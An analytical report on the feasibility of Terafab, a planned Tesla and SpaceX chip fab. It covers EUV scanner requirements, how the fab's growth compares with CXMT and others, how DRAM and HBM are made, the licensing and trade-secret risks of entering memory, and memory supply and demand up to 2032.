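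A supplier can reasonably take an interest in Terafab while doubting that it will reach its target. Orders for the first phase alone would be worth having, and a meeting costs almost nothing. Expanding a factory to serve a million wafers a month is a much bigger risk, because the supplier must pay for the expansion years before Terafab pays for the machines. Firm orders with deposits would therefore be better evidence than meetings. Tesla has begun placing orders for the pilot line, but nobody has reported an order for the later phases.

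### How many EUV scanners a million wafers would need

EUV scanners are the machines that Terafab will find hardest to get in large numbers, since only ASML makes them. The number a fab needs is

scanners = (wafers a month × EUV exposures per wafer) ÷ (exposures one scanner completes a month)

An exposure here means one trip of a wafer through the scanner, which prints one pattern across the whole wafer.

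Patel of SemiAnalysis gave most of the necessary values in his March interview. A 3 nm logic wafer goes through an EUV scanner about 20 times. A scanner exposes about 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time. A month has 730 hours, so one scanner completes

75 × 730 × 0.9 ≈ 49,000 exposures a month.

Patel estimated that the chips for a gigawatt of AI hardware take about 3.5 scanners working for a year. Once the logic wafers are subtracted, that leaves about five exposures for each DRAM wafer, which is reasonable for the newest DRAM generations. Terafab's target then requires:

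- Logic: 300,000 × 20 ÷ 49,000 ≈ 122 scanners.
- Memory: 700,000 × 5 ÷ 49,000 ≈ 71 scanners.

The total is about 193. Memory takes up seven in ten of the wafers but little more than a third of the scanners.

The result depends heavily on how fast a scanner works in practice. ASML rates its current standard model at 220 wafers an hour, nearly three times Patel's figure. That rating assumes a fairly small dose of light, and chipmakers often use much more to get clean patterns. They also lose time on test wafers and adjustments.

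| Assumption | Exposures per logic wafer | Exposures per DRAM wafer | Wafers an hour | Scanners needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's values | 20 | 5 | 75 | 193 |
| More EUV layers on later processes | 25 | 7 | 75 | 252 |
| DRAM with a single EUV layer | 20 | 1 | 75 | 136 |
| Scanners half as fast again | 20 | 5 | 112 | 129 |
| ASML's rated speed | 20 | 5 | 220 | 66 |

Micron's latest DRAM generation uses EUV for only one layer, so the third row is a real alternative, though it requires more work with older scanners. The fourth row roughly matches what ASML has promised for 2030 from a brighter light source. Flash memory would also lower the total because it does not need EUV. A range of about 130 to 250 machines seems reasonable, as no fab runs close to the rated speed in ordinary production.

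ASML delivered 48 EUV scanners in 2025. Patel expected about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by the end of the decade. Terafab would need 193 scanners, which is nearly two years of ASML's output at the 2030 rate. If it bought them evenly from 2028 to 2033, it would take 32 a year, or about a third of ASML's expected output.

Other chipmakers already want these machines. ASML ended 2025 with €38.8 billion of orders for all its products, more than its sales that year. SK hynix's plan to add 450,000 DRAM wafers a month by 2030 would require about 46 scanners if each wafer needs five exposures. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way and plans 13 more fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, plus five or six abroad. It expects to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, and Wallstreetcn cites forecasts of $75 billion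 to $90 billion for 2027. ASML would be unwise to neglect these customers in favor of one that has never run a fab.

ASML could expand, but slowly. Its scanners make light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and focus it with mirrors that only the German firm Zeiss can polish accurately enough. Both companies would have to train people and build workshops years in advance. Terafab therefore has good reason to tell its suppliers now what it expects to need in the 2030s, although ASML will probably want firm orders before it builds anything.

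The 2028 start needs far fewer machines than the target of one million wafers a month. A first phase of 23,000 logic wafers a month would need nine or ten scanners, and the pilot line one or two. ASML could supply those if it chose to, and Musk's claim about faster deliveries is believable for so few machines.

Intel's 14A process makes the number of machines harder to estimate because Intel plans to print some layers with High-NA EUV. These newer scanners draw finer lines and can sometimes replace several ordinary exposures with one. Wei said TSMC would not adopt High-NA until 2030, when he expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough, so Intel and Terafab will have less competition for the first machines. But a High-NA scanner prints only half the usual area at once, about 430 mm², so an 800 mm² AI processor would have to be printed in two joined exposures or divided into smaller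 chips.

Musk has also suggested getting around shortages with custom machines. On 10 October he told a Tesla fan event in Austin by video that TSMC and Samsung did not use them in the fabs he had toured. Terafab, he said, would start with standard machines, then modify them to process more wafers and build its own wherever there was a bottleneck. Tesla designs much of its own factory equipment, and this approach could work for wafer handling, cleaning and some kinds of testing. It cannot work for EUV scanners in the time available. ASML took about two decades to turn EUV technology into a product, with help from Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

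### Growing from the first phase to a million

If everything goes well and Terafab has a full first phase of 23,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028, it would have to add capacity for about 195,000 more wafers a month every year for five years to reach a million by the end of 2033. No chipmaker appears to have sustained a rate close to that. The table applies three real growth rates to Terafab.

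| Precedent | Wafers a month added each year | Terafab would reach one million in |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, in the boom year of 2022 | 130,000 | 2036 |
| TSMC, average from 2020 to 2025 | about 83,000 | 2040 |
| CXMT, average over its first five years of production | about 40,000 | 2053 |

The TSMC figure comes from its reported annual capacity, which grew from about 12 million wafers to 17 million and includes older processes. CXMT is a Chinese DRAM maker that started production in 2019 and had reached roughly 200,000 wafers a month by 2024. It is more like Terafab than the other two are, because it is a well-funded newcomer.

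Samsung and TSMC have often held back expansion for fear of a glut, so these rates are not physical limits. Terafab's owners say they will take everything it can make, so it could choose to build faster. CXMT also had to work under American export controls and could not buy EUV scanners.

The makers of chip machines plan their factories around the growth of the whole industry. At Samsung's 2022 rate, Terafab would need about 25 EUV scanners a year, roughly a quarter of ASML's expected output in 2030, and comparable numbers of every other type of machine. It would also have to hire and train enough people to open the equivalent of two or three large fabs each year, while its first engineers were still learning to run a single fab.

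A late start would push all these dates back. If the first phase takes as long as Rapidus expects to take and opens in 2031, and Terafab then grows at Samsung's best rate, it would reach a million wafers a month in late 2038.

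## How a newcomer could make memory on Samsung's scale

Intel's 14A licence covers only logic chips, and neither Tesla nor SpaceX has said where Terafab's memory process will come from. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM. In the past twenty years only one newcomer, CXMT of China, has reached a large scale.

### Why most of the wafers would carry memory

To write each word of an answer, an AI processor has to read much of the model from memory, sometimes hundreds of gigabytes. If the data comes too slowly, the processor's arithmetic circuits sit idle. AI processors therefore carry a lot of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the DRAM chips inside it take up far more silicon than the processor.

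Nvidia's Rubin processor, for example, has two large computing chips and eight stacks of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, according to a Tom's Hardware report on a board Nvidia had displayed. The computing chips are about as big as a scanner can print in one exposure, according to Jon Peddie Research, and the eight stacks hold up to 288 gigabytes, or 36 gigabytes each. The HBM4 standard allows DRAM chips of 24 or 32 gigabits in stacks of up to sixteen, according to TrendForce's *Following JEDEC’s HBM4 Standard* (2025). Twelve 24-gigabit chips make exactly 36 gigabytes, so a Rubin processor needs 8 × 12 = 96 DRAM chips to go with its two computing chips.

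The area of those DRAM chips is an estimate. SemiAnalysis puts the density of SK hynix's HBM3, an earlier generation, at 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, at which a 24-gigabit chip would cover 150 mm². Newer DRAM is denser, but HBM4 also has twice as many data channels as HBM3, and these need space. A wafer holds about 417 chips of 150 mm², or 65 computing chips of 800 mm². If every chip works, one Rubin processor uses

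2 ÷ 65 ≈ 0.031 logic wafers and 96 ÷ 417 ≈ 0.230 memory wafers.

Memory then accounts for 88% of the wafers, the same share as at the upper end of Bernstein's estimate.

A fuller count lowers this a little. Each HBM stack sits on a base chip, which is a logic chip (Samsung makes its HBM4 base chips on a 4 nm process), so a Rubin processor needs eight more logic chips. Yields also affect the count. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* explains that Nvidia expects to switch off some circuits on every Rubin so that it can sell chips with a few defects, which makes a logic yield of 70% a fair assumption. Chen's *Samsung enlarges 1c DRAM die size, yields stuck at 60%* gives a DRAM yield of about 60% for Samsung's newest generation while it was still immature. A mature process might reach 90%. The last three rows of the table also assume that 89% of finished stacks work.

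| Assumptions | Logic wafers per 1,000 processors | Memory wafers per 1,000 processors | Memory share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chip works, base chips left out | 31 | 230 | 88% |
| Every chip works, base chips included | 50 | 230 | 82% |
| Logic yield 70%, DRAM yield 60% | 75 | 433 | 85% |
| Logic yield 70%, DRAM yield 90% | 75 | 289 | 79% |
| The same, with DRAM chips of 120 mm² | 68 | 228 | 77% |

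All of these shares are above the 70% in Terafab's reported plan, but Terafab also wants chips for cars and robots, which need much less memory. On the fourth row's assumptions, 700,000 memory wafers a month would supply 2.4 million Rubin-like processors. Those processors would use about 180,000 logic wafers, leaving about 120,000 for other chips. So a 70–30 split is sensible for a company that wants both data-centre processors and robots, although nobody has published the reasoning behind it.

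The example also agrees with the earlier output estimates. At about 2,000 watts per processor, the third and fourth rows give 39 and 58 gigawatts a year, one below and one above the 44 to 49 gigawatts calculated from Bernstein's and Patel's figures.

### How DRAM works

A DRAM chip stores each bit in a cell made of one transistor and one capacitor. The capacitor holds a small electric charge to represent a 1 and no charge to represent a 0. The transistor is a switch between the capacitor and a wire called the bitline, which several hundred cells may share.

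To read a cell, the chip sets the bitline to half the supply voltage and closes the switch. Charge flows between the capacitor and the bitline, whose voltage moves by

ΔV = (V/2) × C_s / (C_s + C_b)

where *V* is the supply voltage, *C_s* the capacitance of the cell and *C_b* that of the bitline. With fairly typical values of 1.1 volts, 10 femtofarads and 40 femtofarads, the change is 0.11 volts. An amplifier at the end of the bitline detects whether the voltage rose or fell. Reading disturbs the charge, so the amplifier then writes the bit back. Charge also leaks away without any reading, which is why the chip must refresh every cell many times a second.

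If the capacitance of the cell falls by half, the signal drops to 0.06 volts and becomes much harder to tell from noise. This limits how far engineers can shrink the capacitor. Its capacitance is

C = εA/d

where *A* is the area of its plates, *d* the distance between them and *ε* a property of the insulator that separates them. As cells get smaller there is less floor space for the plates, so DRAM makers build them upwards. They etch a deep, narrow hole, line it with metal, add an insulator a few nanometres thick and cover that with a second layer of metal. A hole 40 nm wide and 1,600 nm deep has the proportions of a drinking straw 5 mm wide and 20 cm long.

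Each etched hole has to stay straight and open all the way down. If the hole narrows, the capacitor stores too little charge, and if the insulator is thin in one place, the charge leaks. A 24-gigabit chip has about 26 billion of these capacitors, or more than 10 trillion per wafer. DRAM designers include spare rows and columns to replace bad cells, but the spares can replace only a small share of them.

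### How much of the skill in logic carries over

Terafab's engineers could apply much of what they learn from 14A to making memory. Logic and memory fabs both need clean rooms, precise lithography and a reliable way to trace a defect back to a machine. Many of their machines also come from the same suppliers.

The capacitor is the largest gap, since a logic process has nothing like it. Logic designers also want transistors that switch quickly and will accept some leakage, whereas a DRAM transistor has to keep almost all of the charge in the capacitor until the next refresh. Logic chips need many more layers of wiring than DRAM. DRAM makers focus on packing identical cells closely and cheaply, because customers can usually buy an equivalent chip from a competitor.

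DRAM development is specialised work. Micron's job advertisement *Process Integration Engineer*, for example, is for a principal engineer to lead development of the capacitor steps for future DRAM generations. Tesla's memory engineer would have a broader job, managing everything from early capacitor design to readiness for high-volume manufacturing, according to Digital Citizen's *Tesla Terafab Hiring Points to In House DRAM and Emerging Memory Development*. That is a reasonable first hire for a team that barely exists, but established DRAM makers divide this work among hundreds of people.

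Even Samsung struggles with new generations of DRAM. Yields of its 1c DRAM were below 30% in 2024 and reached 50% to 70% in tests by June 2025, according to TrendForce's *Samsung's 1c DRAM Yields Reportedly Reach up to 70%* (2025). SK hynix and Micron chose the older 1b generation for HBM4 because it was more mature. Terafab could likewise start with an older process.

### From DRAM chips to an HBM stack

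HBM begins with DRAM chips designed for stacking. Manufacturers differ in the details, but the work goes roughly as follows:

1. **Vertical connections.** The fab etches thousands of deep holes into the silicon, insulates their walls and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias, or TSVs, will carry power and data between the chips.
2. **Bumps and thinning.** Tiny solder bumps go on the front of the wafer. The manufacturer then attaches the wafer to a temporary support and grinds its back until the copper is exposed. A wafer starts out about 775 micrometres thick and ends up at around 50 or less.
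3. **Testing and cutting.** Testers find the bad chips before a saw separates them, because one bad chip can spoil a stack.
4. **Stacking and bonding.** Machines place the chips on top of one another above the base chip, and heat joins the bumps. A resin fills the gaps, holds the stack together and helps heat to escape.
5. **Final testing.** The manufacturer tests the whole stack at speed and temperature. The customer or a packaging company then mounts it beside the processor, usually on a sheet of silicon with very fine wiring.

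According to ServeTheHome, the difficulties SK hynix lists include copper contamination and uneven processing when it makes the vias and bumps, and warping when it handles the thinned chips. Taller stacks add to the difficulty because they need thinner chips. TweakTown's *SK hynix shows off HBM3E 12-Hi chips* reports that SK hynix had to make its chips 40% thinner to fit twelve into the height of eight.

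The vias also take up room. SemiAnalysis found that an ordinary SK hynix DRAM chip stored 85% more data per square millimetre than the company's HBM3. Stacking losses widen the gap, and Micron says HBM needs about three times as much wafer area in total as ordinary DRAM for the same number of bits. SemiAnalysis also considers via-making machines the main bottleneck when a company converts ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. Terafab has a small advantage here because it can plan for these machines from the start.

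Losses compound from layer to layer. If each layer succeeds with probability *p*, a stack of *n* layers works with probability *p*ⁿ. With twelve layers at 99% each, the probability is 0.99¹² ≈ 0.89.

| Success per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |

A newcomer with a 95% yield per layer would lose nearly half of its twelve-layer stacks, and most of the chips in a failed stack would have been good. To make as many working stacks as a rival at 99%, it would need 64% more DRAM wafers. Makers include spare vias, which save some of the stacks counted as lost in the formula.

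A similar problem occurs at the next step, when the manufacturer attaches eight stacks to one processor. If each attachment succeeds 99% of the time, about 8% of finished units have at least one failure. Each unit contains 96 DRAM chips and two expensive computing chips.

The industry is changing how it bonds stacked memory chips. Wccftech reported that SK hynix has verified a twelve-chip stack with hybrid bonding but is still working to raise the yield. Hybrid bonding joins the copper directly, without bumps. By the 2030s, Terafab may therefore have to learn a method that the leaders have only recently mastered. This could help a newcomer slightly, because part of the leaders' experience with bumps would lose its value.

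### What the companies have said about memory

Musk has said since March that Terafab will make memory, and Tesla's recruiting supports this. Tesla's job posting *Sr. Process Engineer, Metal Deposition, Terafab* lists high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as one of three families of chips at the plant, along with processors for cars and robots and chips for satellites. The posting for a memory engineer also covers 3D DRAM, which stacks memory cells inside one chip, and two technologies that keep data without power. None of these sources gives a date for memory production.

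Nobody has named a memory partner for Terafab. In May, TechInsights described the memory side of the project as "wide open" and considered routes from in-house development to a partnership with one of the three leading memory makers. In early October, Shilov still listed only Intel and TSMC as named partners, and TSMC's role was under discussion. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have not announced any agreement to license a process to Terafab or run a memory line there.

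Micron's known role is as a supplier. According to TrendForce's *Tesla’s Terafab Takes Shape in Texas with $16.8B First Phase* (2026), Musk told Tesla's investors in July that Micron had been "making room for Tesla in the years to come" and had reserved significant capacity on reasonable terms. This gives Tesla memory for the next few years and Micron a good business, but a successful Terafab would eventually take that business away.

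Intel is a more interesting possibility. It began as a memory company, left DRAM in 1985 and now seems to want to return. Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO hints at return to the memory business* reported that Tan sees room for innovation in memory and hinted at stacking it with processors. Liang (2026), in *Intel challenges HBM leaders with XBM and ZAM*, describes two Intel designs meant to compete with HBM from about 2030. Intel is developing one of them, Z-angle memory, with SoftBank, the Japanese investment and telecoms group. The two companies have demonstrated a part with eight layers of DRAM on a logic chip, according to Borecraft's *PSMC and AP Memory join the Intel-SoftBank HBM challenger*.

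Intel has also hired a former chief executive of SK hynix, and mentioned this when an analyst asked about its memory plans. Saleem (2026), in *Intel References SK hynix's Ex-CEO When Discussing Its Memory Plans*, connects the remark with an unconfirmed rumour that Intel and SK hynix might build a $28 billion joint factory in Ohio. A product in 2030 would fit Terafab's timetable for a million wafers a month, but Intel would have to show that the technology works in volume production before anyone could copy it.

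### Developing, licensing or hiring

Terafab could develop a DRAM process itself. Its owners can pay for years of failed wafers, and they would owe nobody royalties. But developing a DRAM process takes many rounds of tests, and the pilot line in Austin has only 3,000 wafers a month for logic and memory together. If Terafab starts from almost nothing in 2027, making a competitive ordinary DRAM chip by the early 2030s would be fast, and HBM would come later.

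A licence would save more time. Andrew Lu, an analyst quoted in TechSoda's *Terafab Partnership*, thinks Terafab will probably need to license HBM and flash technology from South Korea. A willing seller would be hard to find. Samsung and SK hynix can sell all the memory they make, and a licence would help create a competitor of Samsung's size. South Korea also protects advanced DRAM as a national core technology, so its government would have a say in any transfer abroad. Micron, which is American, would not face that obstacle. A smaller maker such as Taiwan's Nanya would have less to lose from a licence, but its DRAM is behind the leaders' and it has little experience with HBM.

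A partner could instead build and run its own memory fab at Gibbons Creek, as TSMC might do for logic. This seems the quickest way to fill the memory half of the campus, and perhaps the most attractive to a memory maker, because it could keep its recipes secret. But the arrangement would conflict with Musk's wish to run the plant.

A newcomer might be able to avoid the capacitor altogether. HardverFokusz.hu's *Gelsinger a Z2RAM technológiát támogatja* (2026) describes a design from the startup Nagare Labs that replaces it with a second transistor, whose gate stores the charge. Manufacturers could build the cells directly on a logic chip. If this worked, a company with a good logic process would need much less of the DRAM makers' specialist knowledge. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, says the design can match HBM in density, speed and power use, but he is backing the company.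 A new kind of memory also usually takes many years to reach volume production.

Whichever route it takes, Terafab will want to hire people from the memory makers. Experienced engineers can save it years because they know which approaches failed. Hiring them also carries the greatest legal risk.

### Patents and trade secrets

A patent publishes an invention and lets its owner stop others from using it, even companies that came up with the same idea independently. This protection normally lasts 20 years from the application. Robert Dennard of IBM patented the basic DRAM cell in 1968, and it has been free to use for decades. The patents that matter now cover features such as capacitor structures, buried wiring, bonding and repair circuits, and the three leaders own thousands of them.

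Patents alone would probably not stop Terafab. American courts don't automatically shut down an infringer's production, and many disputes end with a licence fee. But Terafab's owners buy memory from the companies that might sue, and in a shortage those suppliers have other ways to put pressure on them.

Trade secrets cover information that a company keeps confidential, such as the exact gas flows in an etching recipe. Anyone may discover the same recipe independently or take apart a chip to see how it works. An engineer who moves from Samsung to Terafab may use general skill and experience but may not bring files or write down a recipe from memory. American courts can order a company to stop using a stolen secret and can triple the damages if the theft was deliberate. In serious cases, prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

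The line between an engineer's experience and a former employer's trade secrets is often unclear. A careful newcomer therefore documents how it arrived at each step and keeps some new hires away from the work they did before. These precautions slow development, making it harder to meet a schedule that Musk calls very aggressive.

A licence would reduce these risks, but the seller would want to know who the buyer was. As of May, Tesla and SpaceX had not settled the intellectual property rights in their collaboration, according to the SpaceX filing quoted by Electrek.

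### How CXMT became a large DRAM maker

Samsung was itself a newcomer when it entered DRAM in 1983 with a chip design licensed from Micron, and it took about ten years to become the largest producer. Several Taiwanese firms later licensed processes from foreign DRAM makers, but they usually received them late and never caught up. These old cases are of limited use because DRAM was much simpler then, and CXMT is the only newcomer to have succeeded recently.

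CXMT started in 2016 in Hefei, a city in eastern China. An early agreement set the budget at 18 billion yuan, about $2.7 billion. A city investment company was to provide four fifths of it, and GigaDevice, a Chinese chip designer, the rest. GigaDevice's founder, Zhu Yiming, later ran CXMT. China's national chip fund put in more money as the company grew. CXMT needed it because it was still losing money several years after production began, about 32 billion yuan between 2022 and 2024.

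Much of CXMT's original technology came from Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT has said it obtained more than ten million of Qimonda's technical documents, and it later licensed Qimonda's patents from the company that bought them. Qimonda's last processes were at 46 nm, so CXMT's engineers had to develop several further generations. CXMT also recruited from Korea and Taiwan. In December 2025, South Korean prosecutors charged ten people, including former Samsung employees, over the alleged transfer of Samsung's DRAM technology to CXMT. The case makes CXMT a less reliable guide to how quickly a company can progress lawfully.

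CXMT's capacity grew slowly at first. Most of the figures below are estimates by analysts and the press, and for some years other estimates differ from these by tens of thousands of wafers.

| End of year | CXMT's wafers a month | As a share of Terafab's 700,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20,000 | 3% |
| 2020 | 40,000 | 6% |
| 2021 | 60,000 | 9% |
| 2022 | 70,000 | 10% |
| 2023 | 120,000 | 17% |
| 2024 | 200,000 | 29% |
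| 2025 | 240,000–280,000 | 34–40% |

CXMT is heading towards 350,000 wafers a month, according to *CXMT's US$4B IPO fuels DRAM capacity race toward 350,000 wafers a month* (Li, 2026). It sold shares in Shanghai in July 2026. *CXMT reaches 7.67% DRAM share with US$4.4B IPO, 2028 tech roadmap* (Lin, 2026) puts the proceeds at $4.4 billion, while *長鑫存儲上市募資 579 億人民幣！推進下一階段 DRAM 與產能布局* (TechNews, 2026) gives 57.9 billion yuan, or roughly $8 billion. Tencent and ByteDance, two of China's largest internet companies, have started ordering CXMT's server memory after testing it, according to a source in *Can China's memory chip giant CXMT keep thriving* (Liu, 2026).

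CXMT can process well over a third as many wafers as Samsung, but it has only 7.67% of the DRAM market, less than a quarter of Samsung's share. CXMT can't buy EUV scanners and sells mostly ordinary DRAM, so it gets fewer bits and less money from each wafer. Terafab could also get less from each wafer during its first years.

CXMT, the most successful newcomer in DRAM, is still trying to establish itself in HBM seven years after its first production. That should worry Terafab more than anything else in CXMT's record, because HBM is the product Terafab needs most. TechNews lists research on HBM3, which SK hynix began to sell in 2022, among the uses of the new money. Li (2026), in *CXMT IPO leaves HBM off the funding list*, concludes that the company is putting ordinary memory first.

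### How Fujian Jinhua failed

Fujian Jinhua started in the same year as CXMT and also had state money, with a planned investment of more than $5 billion. It arranged for UMC, a Taiwanese logic chipmaker, to develop its DRAM process. UMC hired engineers from Micron's Taiwanese operations, and some brought Micron's files with them.

Micron sued in 2017. In October 2018, when Jinhua was close to starting production, the American government restricted exports to it. Engineers from the American machine makers left the plant within days, UMC stopped its work, and Jinhua never became a significant DRAM producer. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. An American judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024, but by then it had lost more than five years.

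Terafab would not face an export ban at home, and its owners can afford good lawyers. But it resembles Jinhua in planning to get memory from a team whose main experience may be in logic. That team would be under pressure to hire people who already know how to make memory.

### Terafab's growth compared with CXMT's

If Terafab starts making memory at the end of 2028, together with its first logic chips, it would have to add capacity for 140,000 wafers a month each year to reach 700,000 a month at the end of 2033. CXMT added an average of about 40,000 each year in its first five years and about 70,000 each year between 2023 and 2025, when it already had a working process and trained staff.

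At the faster of those rates, Terafab would reach 700,000 wafers a month at the end of 2038 if it started making memory in 2028. That start date also seems very unlikely, because the company was advertising for a memory process engineer in August 2026. If it started in 2031 and grew at the same rate, it would reach 700,000 at the end of 2041.

Terafab has advantages over CXMT, since export controls do not limit which machines it can buy and its owners may have more money to spend. It could also grow much faster than CXMT if an experienced memory maker built its fabs. Without such a partner, it would have to expand twice as fast as CXMT did in its best recent years while learning to make HBM, which CXMT has not yet sold on a large scale.

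## Memory supply and demand up to 2032

Tesla and SpaceX would have little reason to try making memory on this scale if it were easy to buy. At the end of 2026 it is so scarce that phone makers are dropping cheap models. The market-research firm IDC expects makers to ship 953 million smartphones in 2027, almost 25% fewer than in 2025 and the first total below a billion since 2012. It also expects them to ship 227 million PCs, the fewest since 2005 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). IDC mainly blames AI data centres. Locked-in supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the available DRAM and flash capacity.

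Cheap phones are affected most because memory is a large part of their cost. IDC expects makers to sell about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025. It had forecast 285 million for 2027, as 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026) reports. The average price of a phone should rise 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. Part of that rise comes from cheap phones making up a smaller share of sales.

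Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 90 to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the TrendForce survey cited in Borecraft's *Samsung’s P4 HBM pivot tightens the 2027 DRAM crunch*. TrendForce then projected a further rise of 58 to 63% for PC memory in the second quarter (Borecraft's *Samsung expands DRAM production capacity*). Together, the two increases would triple the price in six months. The rises have since slowed. In mid-November, TrendForce expected increases of 10 to 15% in the fourth quarter, 5 to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8% in the second, and 0 to 5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Compounded, the 2027 increases would leave prices 8 to 31% higher at the end of that year than at the start.

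Memory prices are rising more slowly, but memory has not become easier to get. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two to three quarters. This probably refers to the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts, because total output is growing.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that memory would take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when their total capital spending would rise by 50%. On those figures, their spending on memory more than doubles in 2027, while their other capital spending, including processors and buildings, falls by about 9%. They can't keep cutting other spending to buy memory for long, because they need processors to use it.

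### World capacity and another 700,000 wafers

DRAM makers do not publish comparable capacity figures, so any world total is an estimate. The figures below date from late 2025 to mid-2026. Those for Micron and the smaller makers, such as Nanya and Winbond of Taiwan, are especially rough.

| Maker | DRAM wafers a month | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 650,000–700,000 | 35% |
| SK hynix | about 550,000 | 28% |
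| Micron | about 350,000 | 18% |
| CXMT | 240,000–280,000 | 13% |
| Others | about 120,000 | 6% |
| World | about 1.95 million | 100% |

The true total could easily be 10% higher. SK hynix, for instance, planned to reach about 600,000 wafers a month in the second half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly to Double DRAM Capacity in 2H26 to Match Samsung* (2025). Another 700,000 wafers a month, if all were used for DRAM, would add about 36% to the present total.

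### Why wafers and memory grow at different rates

Customers buy bits, and the number of bits on a wafer rises with each generation of DRAM. If that number grew 10% a year, which is plausible, a wafer would hold 1.95 times as many bits in 2033 as in 2026. The industry could then nearly double its memory output without processing more wafers.

HBM works in the opposite direction, since it needs about three times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM for the same number of bits. World output of memory is therefore roughly

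M = W × b × (1 − h + h/3)

where *W* is the number of wafers, *b* the bits on an ordinary DRAM wafer and *h* the share of wafers that carry HBM. If that share rises from 20% to 40%, the term in brackets falls from 0.87 to 0.73, and output drops by 15% although every fab is as busy as before. Makers would need 18% more wafers just to stand still. This is how phone makers can run short of memory while DRAM capacity is growing.

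If all of Terafab's 700,000 memory wafers carried HBM, they would supply only as many bits as about 230,000 wafers of ordinary DRAM. But the effect on the wider market would be larger, because HBM from Terafab would free other makers' lines for ordinary memory.

### What the established makers are building

All four large makers are expanding. Most of the Korean dates in the table come from TrendForce's *Memory Giants Race Ahead* (2026), which relays company statements and Korean press reports. Most of the other dates come from 권. The date for Micron's first new fab in Idaho, the first half of 2027, comes from a post on the forum libretechni.ca.

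| Maker | Project | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Pyeongtaek P5 | Main construction from July 2026, production perhaps in 2028 |
| Samsung | Pyeongtaek P5 Fab 2 | In parallel with P5 |
| Samsung | Yongin, six fabs | First fab in 2029 if possible, all by 2040 |
| SK hynix | Yongin Y1 | First clean room in February 2027 |
| SK hynix | Yongin Y2 | Construction from July 2027, first clean room in June 2029 |
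| SK hynix | Cheongju M17 (flash) | Construction from February 2027, first clean room in December 2028 |
| SK hynix | Yongin, all four fabs | Complete by 2033 |
| Micron | Boise, Idaho, first new fab | First half of 2027 |
| Micron | Fabs in New York, Idaho and Virginia | More than $250 billion of American investment by 2035 |
| Micron | Hiroshima, Japan (HBM) | ¥1.5 trillion investment, no date given |
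| CXMT | Hefei, and a new fab in Shanghai | Heading for 350,000 wafers a month, no date given |

SK hynix has brought the completion of its Yongin site forward from 2045 to 2033. The first of the site's four fabs should be able to process about 360,000 wafers a month. If the other three match it, the site will have room for 1.44 million a month, twice Terafab's memory target, by the earliest year in which Terafab hopes to reach that target. SK hynix can fill the buildings gradually, and probably will if prices fall. Samsung expects P5 and its twin to have about as much capacity together as its four existing Pyeongtaek fabs, according to a Korean press report cited by TrendForce.

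The South Korean government is also backing a new cluster in the country's south-west, with four new fabs and plants for HBM (Uko, 2026, *South Korea unveils $520 billion investment plan with Samsung and SK Hynix*). The government wants the first HBM from there in 2029, but the whole cluster would take about a decade (Saleem, 2026, *SK hynix May Add Just One-Sixth Of Its Planned New Memory Capacity*). Saleem also expects most of SK hynix's growth to come after 2028.

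More spending cannot increase memory supply much in the short run. An industry source quoted by SemiWiki (2026) said in March that a shortage of clean-room space would limit supply in 2026 and 2027. Machines are the next constraint. TrendForce reports that equipment suppliers expect Samsung's and SK hynix's spending to intensify competition for EUV scanners and for etching, polishing and deposition machines. Terafab needs the same machines.

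Suppose that by 2033 SK hynix has reached its 2030 target of one million wafers a month, Samsung has matched it, CXMT has reached 350,000, Micron has grown by half and the smaller makers have not expanded. World capacity would then be about 3 million, and Terafab's 700,000 would add 23% instead of 36%. If SK hynix carries out its chairman's plan to triple wafer output by 2034, and its DRAM output grows in proportion, it alone will have added 1.1 million wafers a month.

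### When the shortage should end

TrendForce expects DRAM prices to level off in the second half of 2027 and fall across all products from the first quarter of 2028, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026). In its pessimistic case, server makers cut purchases further and use up their stocks, and ordinary DRAM prices start to fall in the last quarter of 2027. IDC expects relief in the second half of 2028. Gangwar cites industry sources who expect the shortage to last until 2029 or 2030.

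In July, TrendForce still expected memory prices to keep rising throughout 2027. It became more cautious after some Chinese cloud companies cut their planned purchases of server memory outside long-term contracts. North American companies quickly bought what the Chinese ones gave up, so demand has barely fallen yet. But memory makers and their customers worry about American politics, new export rules, and whether Nvidia will keep helping to finance "neoclouds", younger companies that rent out AI processors.

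On any of these dates, the present shortage would end before Terafab could make memory in large volumes. The shortage can justify long-term contracts with Micron, or help to justify a small first fab. A fab that reaches full capacity after 2032 needs a different justification, because by then the industry may have gone through a glut and be entering another shortage.

### How a shortage becomes a glut

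A memory fab takes two to three years to build, and all the makers see the same high prices at the same time. If the market is short by 20 units and four makers each build 15, hoping to win most of the new business, 60 new units arrive three years later. Some of the original demand may also not have been real, because a customer who expects to get half of an order has good reason to order double. 권 quotes a semiconductor professor who says customers' orders now exceed capacity one or two times over.

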